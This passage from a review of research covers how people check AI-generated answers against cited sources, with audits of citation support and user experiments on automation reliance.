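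Skipping a check is therefore not always automation bias. With the source in another file, a reviewer who checked all 1,000 answers would spend about 83 hours to save 40 hours. A five-minute search is worthwhile only if the reviewer believes that more than 10 per cent of answers are wrong. With the source beside the answer, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent. If checking remains slow, a general warning that AI makes mistakes may do little, because it won't raise most people's estimate of the error rate above 10 per cent.

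The model leaves out a good deal, including the consequences of rejecting right answers. It treats checking as all or nothing, though most people can glance at a source and stop. People also don't calculate like this for each answer. They settle into whatever routine takes the least effort, and may trust an imperfect memory of a document because looking again is slightly more trouble. Even an extra click could put someone off a check they would have said was worthwhile. The formula is best used to predict which way behaviour will move when a display changes one of its terms.

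The chance of finding an error, d, also depends on what the reviewer knows. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A reviewer who doesn't know that two drugs interact can compare every word of the answer with its source and still approve a dangerous prescription.

### Help with finding and help with deciding

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, suggests that the kind of help a machine gives matters as much as the effort needed to use it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For example, an aircraft system might detect ice on the wings, work out how serious it is, advise the pilot to change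 speed, or change the speed itself.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested displays of this sort with pilots in a simulator. One display showed the icing condition, and another showed how to respond to it. Accurate displays helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no display, especially if they had received instructions. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found a similar pattern. More automation improved performance when it worked and worsened it when it failed, especially when the automation chose an action instead of only analysing information.

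An AI explanation that argues for an answer should be riskier than a source passage when the answer is wrong, because the explanation helps the reviewer decide, while the passage helps them find information. In the CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues, reviewers with AI explanations did catch far fewer wrong answers than those with passages.

The cockpit comparison is imperfect, though, because a pilot who sees where the ice is still has to decide what to do, while a reviewer has already read the AI's conclusion before seeing the passage and may read the passage looking for agreement. Passages may therefore protect reviewers less than the aviation research suggests. An unclear passage is especially risky because the answer next to it already offers an interpretation.

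Helping people find information can also mislead them by directing their attention to the wrong place. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had people search terrain for hidden targets while a helmet-mounted display pointed out some of them. The cues made expected targets easier to detect but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Highlighting part of a long clinical note could likewise draw attention away from the sentences around it.

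Whether showing the source exposes an error can depend on how the software chooses the passage. Suppose a patient's dry weight was 80 kilograms in March and a nurse recorded a new value of 76 in June, but the summary still gives 80. Software that searches the record for text resembling the answer will probably show the March note, because it matches exactly. Software that searches for "dry weight" and sorts the results by date will show the June note. Both displays help only with finding information, but only the second would expose the error. The search that Irons and colleagues used was closer to the first kind.

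### Errors that are rare

As AI answers improve, the remaining errors may become harder for people to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

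Even trained radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

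Two habits probably contribute to this. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find. The first habit should matter more when the display opens a 40-page document than when a reviewer compares one sentence with one short passage, because a short passage leaves little to search. The second habit could affect any display. A reviewer who has not seen an error for weeks may well accept an answer that a doctor "stopped" a drug as close enough to a note that reads "hold for now".

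Visual search differs from reading, so the percentages do not carry over, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. That would further reduce the benefit of checking. In the earlier calculation, a lower chance of error reduced the benefit from 2.4 minutes to 29 seconds, with d fixed at 0.8. If rarity also reduced d to 0.6, the benefit would fall to 22 seconds. Reviewers would then check fewer answers and catch fewer of the errors in the answers they did check.

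Experience may not correct them, either. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong and a check has an 80 per cent chance of catching an error, someone who checks 20 answers has a 44 per cent chance of finding no errors. That reviewer could naturally conclude that the tool is very reliable, and would then take any error they later miss as another correct answer.

### What the answer left out

Errors are harder to notice when they are rare, but the passage still contains what the reviewer needs to catch them. When the AI omits something, the passage shown does not contain the missing information. Suppose a hospital doctor writes to a general practitioner with instructions to start a patient on a blood thinner and, two paragraphs later, to stop the patient's aspirin. The AI summary mentions only the blood thinner, and the display shows only the sentence about it. Because the two match exactly, the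 reviewer approves a summary that could leave the patient on both drugs and at greater risk of bleeding.

Better citations would not fix this. A cited passage can support a statement in the answer, but whether the answer is complete depends on everything else in the source. Even if the display attached a perfect passage to every sentence in the summary, it would still show nothing about the aspirin.

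Suppose that, of the 50 wrong answers in 1,000, half contain a false statement and half leave out something important. If a reviewer compares every answer with its passage and catches 80 per cent of the false statements but none of the omissions, the reviewer stops 20 errors, or 40 per cent, and misses 30. This could cause false confidence that more diligence would not correct, because the reviewer has already checked everything on the screen.

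Keeping the whole document on the screen, with the relevant passage highlighted, at least lets the reviewer find the omission. But the reviewer has to read beyond the highlight to find it, which uses up some of the time the display was meant to save. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

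Software can also look for omissions. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks both an AI answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support, and claims in the papers that the answer omits. This goes further than a citation, but most answers should leave out most of a paper, so the software also has to judge which omissions are relevant. It relies on a language model to extract the papers' claims, and if the model misses the sentence about aspirin, the list of omissions will not include it.

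Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with PaperTrail and with another interface that showed ordinary source citations. Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they were no less confident in their edited text and did not change the AI's wording significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the AI to avoid a mentally taxing task. The amount of editing is a rough measure, since changing one word can correct a serious error and a long rewrite can leave it in place. Still, the result is roughly what the cost-benefit model would predict. PaperTrail gave participants more reason to doubt the text, but they found the display cluttered, had limited time, and still had to rewrite the text themselves.

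## How often the cited source supports the answer

Reviewers who check an answer less because it cites a source save time only if cited sources nearly always support the answers. How often sources support answers depends partly on how the software links the two.

### Making the link

The simplest method is to have the model write citations as it answers. It receives, say, ten numbered chunks of a hospital's guidelines from the retriever, with an instruction to put a chunk's number after each statement that relies on it. The software then turns each number into a link. The model predicts these numbers as it predicts words, so nothing confirms that the cited chunk contains the statement. A chunk can also be several paragraphs long. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that individual facts in long medical answers remain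 hard to trace, even with RAG.

Models also often put a single citation at the end of a passage, which can make it unclear which sentences the citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a citation applies to every uncited sentence before it in the passage, but a reviewer might assume it applies only to the last sentence.

Another method adds the links after the model has finished. A program converts each sentence of the answer and of the source into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It calculates the cosine similarity between each answer sentence and each source sentence, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Each answer sentence is linked to the source sentence with the highest score, if that score is above a threshold. PaperTrail,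 the interface by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, uses a threshold of 0.75 to collect possible evidence for each claim in a research paper. It flags evidence in an answer as possibly unsupported only if the score is below 0.55. The researchers chose this lower threshold by trying it on five examples, partly to avoid showing users too many warnings.

Two sentences can be very similar and mean opposite things. Suppose an answer and its source read:

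- Answer: "The patient should take aspirin every day."
- Source: "The patient should not take aspirin every day."

The easiest similarity score to calculate by hand uses word counts instead of embeddings. The answer has seven words, the source has eight, and they share seven, so the score is 7 / √(7 × 8), or about 0.94. "Daily aspirin is recommended" agrees with the answer but shares only one word with it, so it scores 1 / √(7 × 4), or about 0.19. A program that counted words would therefore link the answer to the source sentence, which contradicts it. Embeddings are much better at recognising paraphrases, but the source sentence can still score high because it describes the same patient taking the same drug. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had a language model match the answer's claims to the papers' claims because similarity alone can produce spurious matches.

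### Searching for the smallest sufficient passage

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, take a different approach. Their program, BLIP, looks for a small part of the document from which the model gives the same answer. If a model L answers question Q from the full text T, a selection of sentences P counts as "verifiable provenance" when

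L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q).

The selection is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. To find one, BLIP goes through these steps:

1. It asks the question about the whole document and records the answer.
2. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer.
3. It adds blocks in that order, asking the question again each time, until the model gives an equivalent answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a search that repeatedly halves the range.
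4. It tries deleting sentences from what remains, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.

The ranking makes the search much faster. A document with n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, and even deleting sentences one at a time from a full research paper took more than two hours. BLIP took 4 to 10 seconds on the five main sets of documents and cost slightly more than asking the original question. The passages it found made up 3 to 11 per cent of the text.

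BLIP's passages always reproduce the answer, because the program doesn't stop until they do. But a passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper was published, for which the program might return a reference list entry that happens to have the same year. Similarly, if a question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the program could return only the number 3, because that is also the average.

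Wrong answers create a more serious problem. If the model takes a patient's dry weight from an old note and ignores a newer one, BLIP could delete the newer note because the answer stays the same without it. The reviewer would then see only the note that supports the wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues tested the passages on eight people, using a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in supporting the answer, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, and the others about 21 per cent. Without a good passage, they typically searched for two keywords and skimmed about 18 matches.

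The study was small. It measured how useful people found the passages rather than how many wrong answers they caught, so a convincing passage for a wrong answer could get a high rating. Some passages were enough for the model but not for a person. One from a police record named an officer under "use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force.

### How a citation can fail

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented references from real ones that don't support the answer. There are also less obvious failures, and a single-screen display exposes some of them better than others.

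| Failure | Example | Can the reviewer see it on one screen? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An invented article with a plausible title | Usually, because there is no passage to show, unless the model invents the passage too |
| The source exists but does not support the answer | The answer tells a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but the cited pages do not | Yes, if the reviewer reads the passage |
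| The source supports only part of the answer | A note confirms a new dose but not the stated reason for it | Yes, but only by checking each part |
| The source is out of date | A newer guideline has replaced the one cited | Only if the screen shows the date and the reviewer knows about the newer one |
| The display leaves out contrary evidence | A later note gives a different weight | No, unless the display includes that note |

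The example of the child with the bumped head comes from a real answer in an audit of Google. The reviewer could find the problem by comparing the answer with the cited pages, but comparison does not expose the problem when an answer agrees with an outdated guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that ordinary citations often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. Readers also need to know whether the source supports the claim, is current and suits their purpose.

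An answer can be true even if its citation is faulty. In *Prompt matters*, a 2024 audit, two reviewers checked the sources that chatbots cited about Peyronie's disease, a condition of the penis. Some sources were real but did not contain the cited information. Some links led to a different source from the one named, but that source still contained the information.

### Citation precision and recall

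Citation precision is the share of cited sources that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall, as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines it, is the share of claims that their cited sources support. The difference matters when a sentence has several citations or none, as in this four-sentence answer about a patient:

| Sentence | Cited source | Does it support the sentence? |
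|---|---|---|
| She came to hospital with pneumonia. | Admission note | Yes |
| | Insurance form | No |
| She is allergic to penicillin. | Allergy list | Yes |
| | Letter from her family doctor | Yes |
| She takes 80 mg of furosemide a day. | Pharmacy record, which gives 40 mg | No |
| She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks. | None | – |

Three of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 60 per cent. Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50 per cent. If an auditor ignored the uncited sentence, recall would rise to 2/3, or 67 per cent, although the answer would be no better. The auditor also has to decide how to count partial support, which can change both figures.

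*DeepTRACE* (2025) uses a related measure called citation thoroughness, which is the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer includes. A citation is accurate if the source supports the statement. In the paper's worked example, four of the answer's seven citations are accurate, but the available sources allow ten accurate citations, so thoroughness is 4/10. A low score may be harmless, since a reviewer rarely needs every source that confirms a fact.

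None of these measures shows whether the answer is complete. An answer with only the penicillin sentence would have perfect precision and recall but omit the pneumonia.

### What the audits found

Google places AI Overviews, which are generated answers with links to web pages, above its ordinary search results. Two audits differed widely on how often the cited pages support these answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of claims in answers to trending searches. For health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Does the Citation Matter?* that the cited pages did not support about 43 per cent of cited statements.

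| Audit | Sample | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 98,020 claims from answers to general searches, March–April 2026 | A language model | At most 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements from answers to health questions, September 2026 | A classifier, corrected against human judgements | 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited statements in research reports by 11 leading commercial models | A language model, calibrated by human review | 39–77%, depending on the model |
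| Lin and colleagues | 500 questions about legal contracts | Whether the passage alone gave the same answer | 55–71% when models chose the passage |

Agnoli and colleagues took their 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Their classifier, a model that compares statements with documents, classified 47.1 per cent of the cited statements as supported. When the researchers judged 100 statements by hand, they agreed with the classifier on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the researchers judged the statement supported and the classifier did not. Correcting for these disagreements raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 45.3 to 68.6.

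They suggest that the other audit found fewer failures because it used simpler questions and a different judge. Simpler questions probably explain only part of the difference, because the classifier's support rate in their own sample fell only from 52.2 per cent for the least complex questions to 46.3 per cent for the most complex. The size of the claims may also matter. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* split answers into "atomic" claims, while the health answers averaged about one statement per 40 words. If a long statement contains four facts and the source supports three, an auditor could count one failure among four claims or reject the whole statement.

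The health answers also contained 4,996 factual statements with no citation. If these count as unsupported, the share with support falls to about 40 per cent. This figure excludes statements whose cited pages the researchers could not fully read. Google's answers cited nothing for 17.6 per cent of high-risk questions, where citations would have been especially useful, compared with 6.4 per cent of low-risk ones.

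Onweller and colleagues studied deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the statement citing it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant. But the share of statements supported by the cited page ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic therefore learns little about whether the page supports the statement.

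When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support from the cited sources fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links generally still worked and led to relevant sources. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of combining facts from many sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares systems with several agents to a game of telephone, because each agent passes information to the next. In the two systems with stronger models, the main failure was citation errors in the coordinating agent and invented content in the other agents. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage.

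These figures may be somewhat too low. The audit assigned a final citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer models may do better, though *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a system built for doctors. Physicians judged that 60.6 per cent of the system's cited sources supported its answers.

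Other medical audits check only the references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared references in answers about orthopaedic guidelines with their records in PubMed, a database of medical research. Only 49.34 per cent were correct in every detail. A typing error counted as a failure, so not all the rest were invented. But the study did not check whether the articles supported the answers, so the share of usable citations could be even lower. All nine chatbots that *Trust, truth and transparency* tested on surgical questions gave references when asked, but four gave none otherwise.

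The contract figures from Lin and colleagues measure only whether the sentences a model identified as the basis for an answer led to the same answer on their own. GPT-4o's sentences did so 71 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini's 59 per cent and Gemini 2 Flash's 55 per cent. Choosing the most similar tenth of the contract succeeded 62 per cent of the time. A lawyer might still reject a passage that passed this test, for example because another clause creates an exception. The test also doesn't show how well legal research tools cite court decisions.

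### When support and accuracy come apart

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between an answer's accuracy and how well its sources supported it, though they had expected better-supported answers to be more accurate. Answers without citations scored about as well on the physicians' criteria as answers with them. The model may have relied mainly on its training and then found pages to match, though the audit could not test this. Missing content, which citations do not reveal, accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points the answers lost. The researchers compared whole answers, so accuracy and source support could still be related for individual statements.

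If support were unrelated to accuracy, comparing answers with their sources would be a poor way to find errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 one-sentence answers, of which 50 are wrong, and 43 per cent of the citations fail regardless of whether the answer is right. Rejecting every answer with a failed citation would stop about 22 wrong answers and about 410 right ones. The other 28 or so wrong answers would pass because their sources supported them. Looking for a better source instead of rejecting each answer would take the reviewer about 36 hours, at five minutes per search.

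Health advice can be correct even if the cited page doesn't contain it. But a summary of a patient's record is supposed to match the record, so a reviewer who finds a dose in the summary that appears nowhere in the record has found an error, even if the patient does take that dose.

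## Experiments that add or remove sources

A faulty citation matters more if people take the link as a reason not to look than if they open the source and notice the problem. To find out which they do, researchers have shown sources with some answers and not others, swapped relevant sources for irrelevant ones, and recorded who opens a source when everybody can. Most participants were crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay.

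### Accepting and rejecting answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. They took the facts from children's books and kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right unaided.

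Each question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. The researchers had actually prepared the answers beforehand with ChatGPT, and half were wrong. Some answers appeared alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to web pages, or both. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
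|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues report the difference between these two effects as statistically significant, but not the rise for right answers. The error detection rate therefore rose by ten percentage points with no sign of more false rejections, but participants with links still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

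The last row, with both an explanation and links, is closest to what many AI products now show. Participants who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither. They also rejected the fewest right answers, so the better choice depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held for 1,000 answers with 50 wrong, people would catch about 16 errors with links alone and about 12 with both. But their overall accuracy would be about 71 per cent with links alone and 77 per cent with both, because most answers would be right and people with both would reject fewer of those.

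Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half, but concluded that it was more than two-thirds. Participants sometimes noticed the contradictions, but they still agreed with these wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation didn't contradict itself.

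Participants also took longer when links were present. When answers came without an explanation, links added about 11 seconds on a right answer and 30 seconds on a wrong one. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants spent the extra time on wrong answers resolving conflicts between the answer and the sources. In all, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it.

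Participants opened a link for only 26 per cent of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not open them, and 19.5 per cent when there were no links. Each link led to a whole web page, where participants had to find the relevant fact, so some who opened one may have given up or looked at the wrong part.

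Surprisingly, people who ignored the links did slightly better than people who had none. On these figures, participants caught nearly half of the extra errors without opening a link. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of clicking. The web address alone may also have influenced some participants.

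### Trust in answers with irrelevant sources

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate whether each answer offered a good justification. Wrong answers with no explanation scored 2.81 out of 7 without links and 3.90 with them, even though participants left most of the links closed. The links made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also made those answers look better supported. Confidence rose too, but this is harder to interpret because participants were rating confidence in their own final answers, and some had correctly rejected Theta's.

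*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, focused on trust. The researchers invited 303 crowdworkers to ask ten questions of their own choosing, sent the questions to ChatGPT and cut each response to at most three sentences. Participants saw the responses with no citations, one, or five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the mouse moved over it. For some participants, the addresses were the top Google results for the response. For others, the researchers used addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about income tax.

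Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in answers from 1 to 10. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. This increase seems to depend on people not checking the citations. When participants had inspected a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

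Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking meant just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means being willing to leave them unmonitored. On this view, people check because they are already suspicious. But seeing an address that has nothing to do with the question could also make people suspicious, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

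The experiment has other limitations. Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were right, so they could not tell whether the extra trust was misplaced. Participants only rated the answers and did not have to act on them. A "valid" citation was a search result, and nobody confirmed that the page supported the answer. The researchers also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when they compared zero, one and five citations, although each participant gave ten ratings. This makes the difference look more certain than it is.

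Sohn, Hong and Park's small 2025 pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, measured whether six adults in a laboratory would adopt a chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions. Half of the answers were wrong. A "View Source" button opened either a page that supported the answer or one that was plainly unrelated. Some answers began with "I'm not sure".

When participants opened the source, they adopted 58 per cent of the answers with a matching page and 16 per cent of those with an unrelated one. Across all answers, whether or not participants opened the source, the figures were 60 and 55 per cent. An unrelated source reduced adoption only when participants looked at it. The phrase "I'm not sure" raised the checking rate from 30 to 70 per cent, a large effect, but six people are far too few to rely on.

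The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If they are correct, participants who did not open the source adopted almost every answer with an unrelated page but only about 62 per cent of answers with a matching one, even though they could not have known which pages matched. Sohn and colleagues also did not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers. A page can match a wrong answer, so participants who adopted answers because the source matched may have been adopting errors.

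### Who opens the source

Kim and Sohn did not let participants search beyond the sources supplied, and Ding tracked only whether people checked the supplied citations. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants search elsewhere, as a reviewer who doubts an answer at work usually can. They gave 199 crowdworkers six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer and its links already on the screen. For each person, three of the six chatbot answers were wrong. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other tool. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the address of every page they visited.

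The researchers picked questions on which many sources are nearly right. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects rather than a single animal. Another question was which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. None had, but the chatbot named BlackRock.

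Whether participants checked answers depended mostly on their own habits. Ordinary web pages (pages other than chatbots and AI search summaries) were visited by 82 participants for all six questions, while 63 never visited any. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to search. People searched somewhat more when they thought a question would be difficult for the chatbot, but whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no measurable difference.

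Participants still relied too much on the chatbot even though they had access to the web. The published model implies that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer from the chatbot about 35 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from roughly 20 to 55 per cent. Participants agreed more often with wrong answers from a second version of the chatbot, which used a warm tone and emojis. Each question had four options, so participants who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, rejecting a wrong answer meant getting the question right.

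The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so participants who searched would often have found the same mistake. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy overall, but when the researchers analysed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately, the association was clear only where the chatbot had been right. A second AI answer may have reassured people who were about to reject a correct one.

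The chatbot's own links made up about 1 per cent of the ordinary pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer generally used a search engine and ignored the sources the chatbot offered, though the search button probably encouraged this. Still, a company that counts clicks on its citations could miss most of the checking its users do. Every participant had web access, so the experiment cannot show how many errors that access prevented.

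In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let participants check sources without going to another site. The 208 crowdworkers assessed eight claims of the kind that fact-checking websites investigate, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two of the three groups also saw an AI explanation that quoted the evidence. Participants could open either of two evidence documents beside the verdict by clicking a box once. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

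In the first version of this experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, while thinking aloud. The first three participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI, since they could answer the question without it. The researchers therefore changed the decision to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research", and asked participants to imagine that they had to release an assessment of each claim. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanations disappeared. Two more people tried the new version and paid more attention to the AI.

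In the full experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. They therefore did not accept 64 per cent of wrong verdicts, about twice the best rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The two rates aren't comparable, however. "Do more research" was an easier choice than rejecting an answer, because participants could pick it when they were merely unsure, and they did not then have to do the research. They also chose it for 27 per cent of the right verdicts, and in an office each of those choices would create extra work. Because every participant had the evidence, the experiment could not measure how much difference the evidence made.

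In the group without AI explanations, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Some participants apparently treated the explanation as a summary and relied on it instead of reading the original. The groups with explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts in this study, perhaps because the explanations pointed to particular words in the documents. The drop in reading is still a reason for caution about placing an AI explanation next to a source that the reviewer is supposed to read.

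| Experiment | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one link | 26% of answers with links; 61% of participants never did |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations; 58% of participants never did |
| Sohn and colleagues | Pressing "View Source" | 30% of answers, or 70% after "I'm not sure" |
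| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any ordinary web page | 41% of participants on every question; 32% on none |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening evidence on the same page | 64% of participants opened everything; 1% opened nothing |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Ding and colleagues' finding that citations make people too trusting seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that links make people more careful, but much of the conflict comes from what each study measured. Kim's participants rated wrong answers more favourably when links were present but accepted fewer of them, so ratings alone would have suggested that links do harm. Ding's participants might also have accepted fewer wrong answers when citations were present, but the study did not ask them to accept or reject answers.

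The quality of the sources also differed. Kim and colleagues checked their links and found that all were real and relevant to the question and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding the correct answer even when Theta was wrong. But audits have found that real citations often fail to support the answer, and a reviewer who opens an irrelevant page may learn only that the citation is bad. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. None of these researchers ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which would need enough people, known errors, and citations that fail about as often as they do in working products.

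A source that supports a wrong answer is probably worse than an unrelated one, because an unrelated page gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer. For example, a reader who checks an outdated dose against an outdated prescription will find that they match. Two of the experiments may have included such sources. Yazan and colleagues took their chatbot's wrong answers from common search results and provided working links, but participants seldom opened them. In the pilot by Sohn and colleagues, some wrong answers may have had pages that supported them, but the published results do not separate these answers from the rest.

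Warren and colleagues attribute the high rate of checking in their study partly to putting the evidence inside the task, where participants could open it with one click without leaving the page. The cost-benefit model also predicts more checking when it takes less effort. Warren and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, including the explanations that referred to the evidence and a fact-checking task that may have felt more important than a quiz. High stakes alone don't seem to be enough to make people check, since they cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on links only about 7 per cent of the time, even for questions about health.

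How often people check sources also depends a good deal on the setting. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT over video calls while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT gave sources, these people checked them 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the later online experiment. The sources were links in both studies, but in the calls a researcher was watching and many of the participants had asked for the sources themselves. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant discovered this only by opening a source.

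So the gap between 26 and 64 per cent can arise without any change to the screen. The same gap separates Kim's online experiment from Warren's. A fair test of distance would give the same people the same task and sources, and vary only whether the source opens in place or on another site.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

Crowdworkers have little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, and Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of 10 pence per question, so leaving the links closed can be sensible. A pharmacist checking a dose has far more reason to open the source. Low click rates in these experiments therefore do not show that pharmacists would click as rarely.

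Professionals also work under pressures that the experiments left out. Kim's participants typically finished in about 15 minutes. Nobody was waiting for them, and they didn't have to review dozens of similar documents, such as discharge summaries, in a day. Half of the answers were wrong in the four experiments that controlled accuracy. Professionals using a good system would see far fewer errors and might miss a larger share of them, as people do in visual searches when targets are rare.

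Subject knowledge could help or hinder reviewers in catching errors. Kim and colleagues chose questions that their participants could not answer, so the sources were the main way to find an error. A cardiologist may recognise an impossible dose without opening the source, which would then add little. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. These participants rated their own familiarity with topics such as the plant life of South America, so the result is weak evidence about trained specialists, but it is a reason to test them instead of assuming that they will do better.

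The material also differs, because a quiz answer is a single fact that one good web page can settle, while a clinical summary combines many facts from a long record. A reader of the summary may need to correct one fact and keep the rest, but the participants who judged answers could only accept them, choose another option or ask for more research. The experiments did not test whether people with a source would notice that an answer left out something important, such as an instruction to stop a drug.

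## Experiments that compare ways of showing the evidence

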